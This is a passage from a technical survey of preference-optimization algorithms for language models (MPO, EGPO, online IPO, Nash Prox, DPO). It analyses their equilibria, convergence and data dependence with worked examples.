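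π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp(p(y≻π_{n+1})/τ).

This resembles the SPPO update with step size 1/τ, except that the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The sequence stops changing only when every response with nonzero probability has a win rate of 1/2. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the unregularized game if it starts from a reference with full support. In the two-response example at τ = 0.5, the log-odds of A grow by 0.6 per game, so the probability of A in successive equilibria is 65%, 77% and 86%, approaching 100%.

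MPO takes its name from magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm by Sokota and colleagues in which the reference policy acts as a magnet. Wang and colleagues use it to solve each game and note that it is ordinary mirror descent with step size η/(1 + ητ). Within one game, MPO therefore takes the same kind of step as INPO in theory. Wang and colleagues add that any method whose final policy converges, such as Nash-MD, could solve the individual games.

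COMAL, a meta-algorithm from 2024, follows the same scheme of solving a regularized game and then moving the reference policy to its solution.

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran differs from the one in their theorem. To save memory, it uses a single frozen model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at fixed intervals. If training solves each round completely, the result is the best response to the frozen policy,

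π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y) exp(p(y≻π_n)/τ),

which is exactly the SPPO update with η = 1/τ.

In the three-response cycle, suppose τ = 0.5 and the frozen policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium is uniform, and the KL divergence from it to the frozen policy is 0.057.

| | A | B | C | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.057 |
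| Equilibrium of the regularized game | 48.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 0.051 |
| Best response to the frozen policy | 49.7% | 21.4% | 28.9% | 0.062 |

Solving the game moves the policy closer to the equilibrium, but the best response to the frozen copy moves it further away. MPO's convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the practical algorithm when each round runs to completion.

Zhou and colleagues offer a simpler way to approximate the unregularized equilibrium, which is to run EGPO once with a very small τ. They measure the error by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. With a uniform reference over n responses, τ = ε/(4 log n) is small enough to reach a gap of ε. For a language model, n is the number of possible responses, so with 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, log n is about 1,082. For a gap of 0.05, the formula then gives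 a τ of about 0.00001. The result also assumes that the reference policy produces all responses equally often, which no useful language model does.

### The methods by target

The table gives each update in the same notation, with m_t for the geometric mixture of π_t and π_ref at weight ητ.

| Method | Next policy is proportional to | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent, INPO | m_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_t)) | Regularized equilibrium |
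| EGPO | m_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_{t+1/2})) | Regularized equilibrium |
| SPO, SPPO, DNO in theory | π_t(y) exp(η p(y≻π_t)) | Unregularized equilibrium |
| ONPO | π_t(y) exp(η [2p(y≻π_t) − p(y≻π_{t−1})]) | Unregularized equilibrium |
| MPO in theory, COMAL | π_t(y) exp(p(y≻π_{t+1})/τ) | Unregularized equilibrium, through regularized games |

In the last row, t counts whole games instead of single updates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* lists MPO among the methods that target the regularized equilibrium, which is correct for each game in the sequence but not for the sequence as a whole.

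There can be several unregularized equilibria, although Wang and colleagues describe the equilibrium as unique. When there are several, the starting policy influences which one a method reaches. For example, if raters are indifferent among all responses, MPO and SPPO both stay at their starting policies.

Wang and colleagues object to the regularized equilibrium because it departs from what raters prefer. In the two-response example at τ = 0.5, it gives the less preferred response 35% of the time. The objection is strong if the preference function is accurate for every response the policy might learn to write. But training usually relies on a learned preference model, which is one of the reasons Munos and colleagues gave for the penalty. MPO loses much of the penalty's protection against errors in that model because each new game measures distance from the latest policy, so the total distance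 from the original model can keep growing.

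## Whether training converges to the shared equilibrium

Online IPO, self-play and mirror descent all leave the regularized equilibrium unchanged, but their updates can either shrink or magnify small deviations from it. Either can happen in the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8, depending on τ and the step size. The reference policy in this example is uniform, and the equilibrium is uniform for every τ.

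### A fixed point that repels training

The most direct way to solve the equilibrium equation is to put the current policy into the right-hand side and jump to the result:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻π_t)/τ).

Each policy is then the best response to the previous one. A developer does the same thing by sampling pairs from the current model, fully minimizing the offline IPO loss, and repeating with the same reference policy.

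Suppose τ = 0.1 and the first policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter each. After four jumps, the policy answers A 80% of the time. The next three policies answer C 91% of the time, B 90% and A 89%, in that order. Each policy favors the response that beats the previous favorite, and the swings grow instead of dying out.

A linear approximation explains the growth. Let δ be a small deviation of the three logits from the uniform policy, with entries that sum to zero. It changes the probabilities by δ/3, and the win rates therefore change by

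Rδ = 0.1 (δ_B − δ_C, δ_C − δ_A, δ_A − δ_B).

For every deviation δ, the vector Rδ is perpendicular to δ and 0.3/√3, or about 0.173, times as long. The cycle therefore pushes a policy with too much A towards C and away from B, rather than back towards less A.

Jumping to the best response replaces a small deviation δ from the uniform policy with Rδ/τ, which is 0.173/τ times as long. Repeated jumps that start near the uniform policy therefore converge to it if τ is above 0.173 and move away from it if τ is below 0.173. At τ = 0.1, each jump makes a small deviation 1.73 times as long.

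Mirror descent takes only part of the jump:

δ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)δ_t + ηRδ_t.

The two terms are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared length changes by the factor

(1 − ητ)² + 0.03η².

This is below 1 exactly when η < 2τ/(τ² + 0.03), so at τ = 0.1, η must be less than 5. The full jump corresponds to η = 1/τ = 10.

| Step size and τ | Length of the deviation is multiplied by | Turn per step |
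|---|---|---|
| η = 10, τ = 0.1 (best response) | 1.73 | 90° |
| η = 5, τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 60° |
| η = 2.5, τ = 0.1 | 0.87 | 30° |
| η = 1, τ = 0.1 | 0.92 | 11° |
| η = 1, τ = 0 | 1.01 | 10° |

For small steps, the penalty shrinks the squared length by about 2ητ, while the turn stretches it by only 0.03η². Training therefore converges for any positive τ if the step is small enough. Without the penalty, nothing offsets the stretching, and mirror descent spirals outward at every step size.

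Near the uniform policy, online IPO behaves the same way. Its gradient has an extra factor π(y), which is 1/3 for every response here, so a learning rate of λ on the unscaled loss corresponds to a mirror-descent step of 4λ/(3τ). At τ = 0.1, the limit on the learning rate is λ = 0.375.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated rounds of IPO in which the new policy supplies some of the next round's data and may also replace the reference. They prove that training can oscillate when preferences form a cycle and can collapse onto extreme policies when preferences are strongly ordered, and they identify settings that guarantee convergence. (Their β is 1/τ, so a large β means weak regularization.) In the cyclic example, if a share s of the responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed uniform sampler, each jump multiplies the deviation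 by 0.173s/τ. At τ = 0.1, the jumps converge when s is below 58%. In a less symmetric game, the fixed data would also move the point at which training stops, as it does in IPO-MD.

### Mirror descent with small steps

The linear approximation applies only to policies already close to the equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues proved global convergence for magnetic mirror descent, which is ordinary mirror descent with a rescaled step. Their theorem has a short direct proof for the preference game.

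Write π* for the equilibrium. It satisfies the mirror-descent update with π* on both sides, so subtracting the update for π_t gives

log(π*(y)/π_{t+1}(y)) = (1 − ητ) log(π*(y)/π_t(y)) + η [p(y≻π*) − p(y≻π_t)] + c.

Multiply by π*(y) − π_{t+1}(y), sum over responses and rearrange:

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) + ητ KL(π_{t+1}‖π*) = (1 − ητ)[KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)] + ηE,

E = Σ_y Σ_y' (π*(y) − π_{t+1}(y)) p(y≻y') (π*(y') − π_t(y')).

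If the last factor contained π_{t+1} instead of π_t, E would vanish by the same cancellation that makes the equilibrium unique. So we can replace that factor with π_{t+1}(y') − π_t(y'), the distance the policy moved in this step. Let L be the largest value of |p(y≻y') − 1/2|. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by a KL divergence, then gives

E ≤ 2L √(KL(π_{t+1}‖π*) KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)) ≤ τ KL(π_{t+1}‖π*) + (L²/τ) KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t).

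The first term cancels against the left side. The second is no larger than the negative term on the right if η ≤ τ/(L² + τ²), and what remains is

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*‖π_t).

The divergence falls by a fixed fraction at every step, from any starting policy with full support. In the cyclic example, L = 0.3, so at τ = 0.1 the proof allows steps up to η = 1 and guarantees a 10% reduction per step. This bound is conservative, since the limit for convergence near the equilibrium is η = 5. Because L never exceeds 1/2, η = 0.38 guarantees convergence at τ = 0.1 for any preferences and any number of responses. Sokota and colleagues observed the same geometric convergence in simulated games, including matrix games of up to 50 by 50 actions derived from the board game Diplomacy.

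A table comparing algorithms by Zhou and colleagues appears to contradict this. For online mirror descent in the regularized game, it lists a convergence guarantee only for the average policy, not for the last iterate. Yet it lists last-iterate convergence for INPO, which they call a minor modification of mirror descent.

The "No" describes the classical analysis, not how the update behaves. That analysis bounds regret, the payoff a player loses by not having played the best fixed policy from the start, and low regret implies convergence only of the average policy. The proof above shows that the policy itself converges in the regularized game when the steps are small, so the answer there is "Yes". The INPO guarantee assumes that no policy in training is far from the reference, and Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this. The assumption does hold for exact updates that start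 at the reference, because each step averages the old log-ratios with the win rates divided by τ, which keeps the gap between any two log-ratios to at most 1/τ.

The "No" is correct for the unregularized game, as the last row of the step-size table illustrates. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews results showing that mirror descent's policies can cycle or behave chaotically in that game, even while their average converges.

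L overstates how hard most games are. In the definition of E, both differences of policies sum to zero, so subtracting any function of y alone or of y' alone from p(y≻y') doesn't change E. L can therefore be redefined as the largest entry left after the best such subtraction. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses this quantity, divided by τ, to measure how far preferences are from additive scores. It is zero when there are only two responses, and a single best response then reaches the equilibrium. It is small when a Bradley–Terry model with small reward differences generates the preferences. In the cycle, it is 0.3/τ because no such subtraction reduces the largest entry.

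Koriyama and Liang prove that repeated best responses converge from any start if their measure is below 1. For the cycle, this requires τ above 0.3, whereas the linear approximation requires only τ above 0.173. They also give a mirror-descent scheme in which the policy plays against a best response to itself, which converges geometrically for every τ. For the cycle at τ = 0.1, their bound is again a 10% reduction per step.

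### Slower guarantees and faster methods

Nash-MD's guarantee is weaker than the one for plain mirror descent, although the mixture opponent was meant to ease the proof. With its shrinking step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium after T steps is at most

8/(τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.1, this bound on the divergence falls to 0.01 after 80,000 steps. Mirror descent from the reference policy starts at a divergence of at most 1/(2τ) = 5, and with η = 0.38 its bound falls to 0.01 after about 160 steps. These are upper bounds, so the difference in step counts may be smaller in actual runs.

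EGPO, which takes a trial step first, has a geometric rate as well. Zhou and colleagues prove

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T KL(π*‖π_0), for η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1),

where n is the number of responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, the largest permitted step is 0.14. For a language model, n is the number of possible texts, and the permitted step is effectively zero.

The step limit comes from the proof technique and doesn't reflect the method's strength. In the cyclic example, a step in the direction of rotation follows a tangent and leaves the circle. EGPO corrects for this by using win rates measured further round the circle, where the update tilts inward. At τ = 0.01, mirror descent is stable only for η below 0.66, and even with its best step size it needs about 420 updates to halve a small deviation. EGPO with η = 4 shrinks the deviation by 18% per iteration. At τ = 0.1, EGPO's advantage is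 modest. One iteration with η = 2.5 leaves 65% of the deviation, while two mirror-descent steps, which take the same computation, leave 75%.

Looking ahead itself pushes the policy toward the equilibrium, so it can work without any penalty. The optimistic update that ONPO uses can also work without one. For the unregularized cycle with η = 1.5, each optimistic step shrinks a small deviation by about 4%, while each ordinary step increases it by about 3%.

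*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic updates eventually converge at a geometric rate to an unregularized equilibrium. During an initial period, the policy may oscillate, and neglected responses must regain probability. Earlier work required a unique equilibrium and had constants that grew exponentially with the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability. The new proof allows several equilibria and reduces this growth to polynomial.

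It assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The two-response example violates this assumption because its only unregularized equilibrium puts all probability on A. A language model's full response space also violates it if some text does worse than another against every opponent, as gibberish surely does.

Cai and colleagues instead have players play their running average policies. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, players can still recover the win rates that the underlying algorithm needs. The new algorithm's latest policy is then the underlying algorithm's average policy, and the gap falls in proportion to log n/T. This works when policies are stored as tables of probabilities, but a neural network would have to learn to imitate the average at every step.

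They also point out that approximating the unregularized equilibrium with a very small τ requires choosing τ according to the planned number of steps, and that the guarantee applies only at the end of the run.

### Online IPO with shared parameters

All these proofs treat the policy as a table of probabilities or logits. Tiapkin and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for online IPO when a parameterized policy follows gradient steps. They measure progress by suboptimality, which is how much a best reply could gain against the policy, penalties included. Their main assumptions are that

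- the policy changes by at most G per unit change in the parameters;
- the payoff against a fixed opponent is a smooth function of the parameters;
- the squared gradient is at least 2m times the suboptimality, up to an approximation error.

The last condition is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It allows a non-convex objective but rules out flat regions where the policy is still poor. If τm ≥ G² and gradients are exact, suboptimality shrinks geometrically to a floor that reflects the network's approximation error.

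The bound on τ arises because, unlike in ordinary optimization, where the target is fixed, each update also changes the opponent, the policy that the next best reply has to beat. The proof requires the gain from a step to exceed this shift in the opponent.

The bound is extremely strict in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues' appendix gives the constants for a policy with a separate logit for each response. With three responses and a uniform reference, the bound requires a τ of about 13. At that τ, the equilibrium can change the odds between two responses by at most 8%. For any policy with separate logits, the bound is never met when τ is 1 or less.

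Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the bound is necessary or an artifact of the proof. Close to the equilibrium, it is not necessary, even for a neural network, provided that the network can represent the equilibrium. Let v be a small deviation of the parameters, F the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, K the matrix with entries p(y≻y') − 1/2, and H = diag(π) − ππᵀ, which turns changes in logits into changes in probabilities. Under very small self-play steps, v changes at the rate

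(FᵀHKHF − τFᵀHF) v.

K is antisymmetric because p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1. This makes the whole first matrix antisymmetric, so it can rotate v without changing its length. The squared length of v therefore changes at the rate −2τ vᵀFᵀHFv, which is negative unless v leaves the policy unchanged. So for every positive τ, online IPO with exact gradients and small enough steps converges to the equilibrium if it starts close enough.

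This argument relies on drawing the pairs from the current policy. With uniform pairs, as in Online IPO 1, the first matrix becomes FᵀKHF (with the columns of F centered), which is generally not antisymmetric when a network shares parameters. The preference term can then push the policy away from the equilibrium as well as around it. Uniform pairs don't cause this problem with separate logits, because the update is exact mirror descent.

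If the network can't represent the equilibrium, its curvature adds further terms and the result no longer applies. The result also doesn't rule out other stationary points far from the equilibrium.

### Nash Prox

To remove the lower bound on τ, Tiapkin and colleagues put online IPO inside an outer loop. Each outer step adds a penalty of strength τ' for leaving the previous outer policy π_k and approximately solves the new game. The total regularization becomes τ + τ', which can be made large enough for the inner theorem to apply. The original equilibrium remains the target because the extra penalty has no effect on the equation once π_{k+1} = π_k. Unlike COMAL and MPO, the method keeps the original reference in every game.

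In the cyclic example at τ = 0.01, adding an extra penalty of τ' = 0.1 raises the largest stable mirror-descent step from 0.66 to 5.2. Solving each outer game exactly reduces a small deviation from the equilibrium to 49% of its previous size.

The combined method converges for any τ up to 1. With a separate logit per response, it needs on the order of 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons to reach suboptimality ε. For more general policies over many prompts, it needs on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. With separate logits, the constants omitted from these orders grow exponentially with 1/τ, so convergence at small τ is guaranteed but may be slow.

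Nash Prox is the practical version. In place of the previous outer policy, it uses a slowly moving average of the model's parameters.

### Simulations on small games

Zhou and colleagues compared several methods on games with known preferences, exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. EGPO's error fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as its theorem predicts. Mirror descent did almost as well at the larger values of τ, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at τ = 0.01. Both results match the calculations for the cycle.

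Online IPO 2, the version with pairs from the current policy, did not reach a geometric rate of convergence in these runs. The linear analysis suggests that the rate may be geometric but slow, because near the equilibrium the penalty's pull in a given direction can be as weak as τ times the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. Nash-MD-PG converged only when τ was large.

Tiapkin and colleagues tested online IPO, EGPO and Nash Prox on rock-paper-scissors, with the winning move preferred with probability 1. They set τ = 0.01 and used a reference policy that strongly favored one move. Online IPO fluctuated more than the other two methods. EGPO was steadier at first, and Nash Prox did better later. Suboptimality sometimes rose during training for all three.

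They cite this non-monotone progress as evidence that online IPO needs the lower bound on τ. But suboptimality can rise while the policy is getting closer to the equilibrium. Take the 0.8 cycle at τ = 0.01 and compare two policies at the same distance from uniform:

| A | B | C | Suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.3% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 0.026 |
| 33.3% | 43.3% | 23.3% | 0.049 |

A and B are equally good replies to the first policy, and neither gains much. A is the only best reply to the second policy, where it gains twice as much. The rotation moves the first policy towards the second in a sixth of a turn. With small steps, the penalty shrinks the deviation by only about 6% during that time, so suboptimality rises to roughly 0.045 even though the policy is approaching the equilibrium. This temporary rise rules out a proof in which suboptimality falls at every step, but it doesn't rule out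 convergence.

A harder test used 100 responses, preferences that varied with a random context, and a small neural network as the policy, again at τ = 0.01. Nash Prox reached the lowest suboptimality, averaged over 25 runs. Every baseline, including online IPO, got worse at some points during training, and EGPO's lookahead was not enough to stabilize it. Online DPO diverged, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to its objective not being designed to solve the preference game. The moving average also worked better than copying the current model at fixed intervals.

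These runs used the Adam optimizer and sampled batches, so they don't isolate the effects of the network from those of noise. But they do show that a guarantee for separate logits can fail to predict which method is steadiest in a network.

### Noisy comparisons and responses nobody samples

With sampled comparisons, a constant step usually leaves some error. For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues bound this error in KL divergence by

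4σ² log(3n)/τ,

where σ² measures the noise in each estimated win rate. A single verdict has σ² of up to 1/4. With three responses and τ = 0.1, bringing the bound down to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per response at every update. Tiapkin and colleagues' proof for online IPO lets the error go to zero, but the batch has to grow in proportion to the number of steps, because noise moves the opponent as well as the policy.

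More comparisons don't help if the policy never samples the responses that matter. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, construct a game in which INPO stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, for as long as the total number of samples is below about

(δ/4) e^{1/(4τ)}.

The threshold is trivial at τ = 0.1 but about 9 billion at τ = 0.01 and δ = 1/2. The obstacle is a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The equilibrium can raise the odds of such a response by a factor of up to exp(1/τ), so it can be important to the game even if it is absent from the data. The convergence theorems for exact updates avoid this problem by assuming every win rate is known.

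Nan and colleagues' remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find opponents for which the existing comparisons provide little information. Another term in the loss keeps each new policy close to the last. The number of samples needed then no longer grows exponentially with 1/τ, although the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³. A variant with a faster rate must solve a full minimax problem in every round.

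For language models, an approximation that takes less compute replaces the search. When Llama-3-8B was trained with eight times the default step size and a quarter of the default τ, INPO ended up performing worse than its starting model, while the exploratory method stayed above it. A scalar reward model supplied the training preferences, so preference cycles are unlikely to have caused INPO's failure.

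## Where DPO and offline IPO settle

Many developers collect one preference dataset and never refresh it, so all the responses come from a fixed data policy μ. Training then minimizes a fixed loss, so the oscillations of self-play cannot arise, but the policy that minimizes this loss depends on μ.

### Two fits to the same win rates

As before, offline IPO returns the best response to μ, π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻μ)/τ). DPO has a logistic loss in place of IPO's square,

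−E[log σ(τh(y⁺, y⁻))],

where h is again the gap between two log-ratios. Define r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that τh(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). The DPO loss is then the negative log-likelihood of a Bradley–Terry model with rewards r. If each response has its own logit, the policy can express any rewards, so DPO finds the best-fitting rewards r_μ and returns

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_μ(y)/τ).

This is the RLHF solution for r_μ. It exists whether or not raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, but if they don't, r_μ is a compromise between comparisons that no single set of rewards can match. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, apart from a constant, the loss is the average KL divergence from the true preference to the predicted one, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the two responses in a pair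 are drawn independently from μ, this weight is proportional to μ(y)μ(y').

To find r_μ, differentiate the loss with respect to the logit of y. The result is

−2τμ(y) [p(y≻μ) − Σ_y' μ(y') σ(r(y) − r(y'))],

which is zero for every response in the data when

p(y≻μ) = Σ_y' μ(y') σ(r_μ(y) − r_μ(y')).

The right side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y against μ. The best Bradley–Terry model therefore correctly predicts every response's win rate against the data policy, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Munos and colleagues prove this in an appendix.

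So once μ is fixed, both methods depend on the preferences only through the win rates p(y≻μ). They also rank responses in the same order. The right side of the last equation increases with r_μ(y), so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher reward, just as it gets a higher log-ratio from IPO.

At the same τ, DPO moves the log-odds between two responses at least four times as far from the reference as offline IPO does. This is because the slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so the gap between two rewards is at least four times the gap between the two win rates. In the earlier two-response example, with a preference of 0.8 for A, a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, offline IPO gives log-odds of 0.6 and DPO gives log(4)/0.5 = 2.77. The offline IPO policy therefore answers A 65% of the time, and the DPO policy 94%.

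On a finite dataset, the difference can be even larger. Long responses rarely repeat, so a typical pair is compared only once. If A and B appear only in one comparison, which A wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between them grows and has no minimum at any τ. The IPO loss has its minimum at a gap of 1/(2τ).

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive a closed form for the DPO solution in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by assuming that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent. The reward of y is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. Pukdee and colleagues derive the same formula. For pairs drawn from μ and then labelled, the frequency ratio equals p(y≻μ)/(1 − p(y≻μ)). But labelling makes the two responses dependent unless raters are indifferent among all responses, so the formula is an approximation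 for such data. In the two-response example with a uniform μ, it gives A a probability of 92% instead of 94%.

### The cycle with unbalanced data

In the three-response cycle with preferences of 0.8, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, suppose the data policy samples A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy μ | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Win rate against μ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
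| Fitted reward r_μ | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offline IPO | 21.6% | 6.5% | 71.8% |
| Offline DPO | 0.7% | 0.004% | 99.3% |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

C beats A, the over-represented response, so C has the highest win rate and both methods favor it. The preferences alone give no reason to favor C. If the data policy had generated B most often, both methods would have favored A.

The fitted rewards imply that 62% of raters prefer C to A and 73% prefer C to B. The true figures are 80% and 20%. The first estimate is too low, and the second is too high by three times as much. But A is three times as common as B in the data, so the errors cancel in C's win rate.

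Most of the gap between 72% and 99% comes from a difference in scale, not from the Bradley–Terry model's inability to represent a cycle. With τ = 0.4 instead of 0.1, DPO gives C 73%, almost the same as offline IPO at τ = 0.1. IPO makes no Bradley–Terry assumption, yet the same unbalanced data also pulls it towards C.

Zhang and colleagues object that a policy trained with offline IPO to beat μ may still lose to some other policy. Here, always answering B wins about 65% of the time against the offline IPO policy and 80% against the DPO policy. Even after both players' KL penalties, it has a payoff of 0.58 against the IPO policy, whereas no policy can get more than 0.5 against the equilibrium.

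### When the offline solutions match the equilibrium

Offline IPO finds the regularized equilibrium π* if and only if p(y≻μ) − p(y≻π*) is the same for every response y, because normalizing the policy cancels any constant difference.

This condition holds when μ = π*. The equilibrium policy is the best response to itself, as the equations of Zhou and colleagues show, so offline IPO trained on data from that policy recovers it. This is little help in practice, since a developer would already need the equilibrium policy to generate the dataset. The condition also holds for any μ when there are only two responses, because the opponent then has no effect on the difference between their win rates. With three responses, μ usually matters. In the cycle with a uniform reference, any non-uniform μ changes the win-rate gaps, so offline IPO finds the equilibrium only when μ is uniform.

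Even with only two responses, A and B, the DPO solution matches the equilibrium only if p, the preference for A over B, is 1/2. The log-odds of A over B, relative to the reference, are log(p/(1 − p))/τ for DPO and (p − 1/2)/τ for the equilibrium. With three or more responses, the DPO solution can coincide with the equilibrium by accident for a particular μ. In the cycle with a reference close to uniform, this happens when μ lies about a quarter of the way from the uniform policy to the equilibrium.

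If raters do follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO is the method that doesn't depend on the data policy, because the true rewards fit every pair perfectly, however the pairs are weighted. Munos and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the best-fitting rewards get even one preference wrong, some other data policy covering the same responses leads to different rewards.

Offline IPO's solution still depends on μ under Bradley–Terry preferences. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.8 each. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, offline IPO gives A log-odds of 2.8 over B if 80% of the data is A and the rest is split evenly between B and C. If 80% is C instead, the log-odds fall to 1.7. DPO gives 13.9 on either dataset.

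Chen and colleagues prove that offline IPO with a uniform reference still ranks responses correctly for any μ if preferences grow stronger along a single ordering, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. They also give conditions under which data that favors the better responses widens the gaps between responses, as in the example.

Without that structure, μ can change the ranking even if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, while C beats B with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but on uniform data its win rate is 0.51 and C's is 0.63. Offline IPO ranks A first only if B makes up less than 2.5% of the data. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some μ ranks it first, but no single μ does so for every set of preferences. DPO has the same problem because it ranks responses by the same win rates.

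### Online DPO and Appendix F

Online DPO draws each batch of pairs from the current policy, with no gradient through the sampling. Its stationarity condition is the offline one with μ replaced by π:

p(y≻π) = Σ_y' π(y') σ(τh(y, y')) for every y.

Appendix F of the paper by Calandriello and colleagues asks whether the regularized equilibrium satisfies it. At the equilibrium, τh(y, y') = p(y≻π*) − p(y'≻π*). Substituting this gives their Lemma F.5, which states that π* is a stationary point of online DPO if and only if

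p(y≻π*) = Σ_y' π*(y') σ(p(y≻π*) − p(y'≻π*)) for every y.

Theorem F.6 covers the case of two responses. If raters prefer A to B with probability p, the condition simplifies to

p = σ(p − 1/2).

At p = 0.8, the right side is 0.57. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so the right side is closer to 1/2 than the left except at p = 1/2, where the two are equal. With two responses, online DPO therefore stops at the equilibrium for the same τ only if preferences are even.

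Calandriello and colleagues remark that the condition seems hard to satisfy in general. The bound on the slope shows exactly how hard. Let w be the highest win rate of any response against π*. For x ≥ 0, σ(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4. The average win rate of π* against itself is 1/2, so the condition for the response with win rate w implies

w ≤ 1/2 + (w − 1/2)/4.

This is possible only if w is 1/2. Then no response has a win rate above 1/2, and since the average is 1/2, every win rate is 1/2. The exponential factor in the equilibrium equation is therefore the same for all responses, so π* = π_ref. Conversely, if the reference policy is the equilibrium, both sides of the condition are 1/2. So online DPO and online IPO share the equilibrium at the same τ only if the reference policy is already the equilibrium.

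This explains the exception that Calandriello and colleagues note for rock-paper-scissors preferences with a uniform reference. The uniform reference is already the equilibrium of that game, so online DPO stops there too. The exception depends on the reference as well as the cycle. If the reference instead gives A a probability of 50% and B and C 25% each, then at τ = 0.1 the equilibrium of the 0.8 cycle gives A, B and C about 37%, 26% and 37%. Online DPO has a stationary point at about 34%, 31% and 35%, close to what online IPO would reach at τ = 0.025.

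Theorem F.7 covers Bradley–Terry preferences. At the RLHF solution for the true rewards, σ(τh(y, y')) equals p(y≻y') for every pair, so the gradient is zero whichever policy generates the data, and the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO. It is the only stationary point that gives every response nonzero probability, because offline DPO has only one solution on data from such a policy.

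The theorem states that the RLHF solution is a critical point of "offline IPO" for any μ, but the proof is for offline DPO, and the statement would be false for IPO. In the two-response example at τ = 0.5, the RLHF solution answers A 94% of the time, while the offline IPO solution does so 65% of the time.

### Responses missing from the data

Like the offline IPO loss, the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between the probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Calandriello and colleagues point out that offline DPO therefore has infinitely many solutions. The loss doesn't change if we scale down the probabilities of the sampled responses by a common factor and give the freed probability to responses missing from the data.

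For example, the two-response problem could have a third response, C, that never appears in the data. At τ = 0.5, the loss requires only that A be 16 times as probable as B. A policy can meet this requirement by giving A 94% and C almost nothing, or by giving C 99% and splitting the rest 16 to 1 between A and B, even if C is gibberish. A Bradley–Terry assumption doesn't help, since the data contains no information about C's reward.

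The starting point and the network determine which of these solutions training reaches. With a separate logit per response, gradient descent never moves the logit of C, which appears in no comparison. The probability of C can still change, because it also depends on the other logits through the normalizing constant. Pan and colleagues therefore err in stating that the probability of a missing response doesn't change during training. If all three responses start at 1/3, DPO raises the logit of A by 1.39 and lowers that of B by the same amount. The final policy gives A 76%, B 5% and C 19%, so C loses almost half its probability.

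After the correction, Pan and colleagues are still right that DPO has no direct way to promote a good response that the dataset lacks. In a neural network, however, updates to A and B also change the logit of C, in a direction that depends on how the network represents the three texts.

The same problem can arise when every response appears in the data but some pairs are never compared. If a dataset compares A only with B and C only with D, the Bradley–Terry fit determines the reward difference within each pair but not between A and C. Drawing both responses independently from μ avoids this in theory, because every pair then has some chance of appearing.

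### What fresh data repairs

Sampling new pairs from the latest policy helps most when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO run in rounds, each on a new batch sampled from the current policy, with any method that learns from a single dataset sampled from the starting policy. The reference policy stays fixed throughout. The result depends on a coverage constant C, which is large when a sampling policy seldom produces the variety of responses needed to identify the target policy.

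In the worst case, learning the target's parameters to within an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons if they all come from the starting policy. DPO needs only on the order of C log(1/ε) if it draws each new batch from the current policy. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000C comparisons for the fixed dataset and about 5C for fresh batches. Fresh batches help because the first one moves the policy roughly into the right region, where its own responses are more informative about the target, so each later batch reduces the error further.

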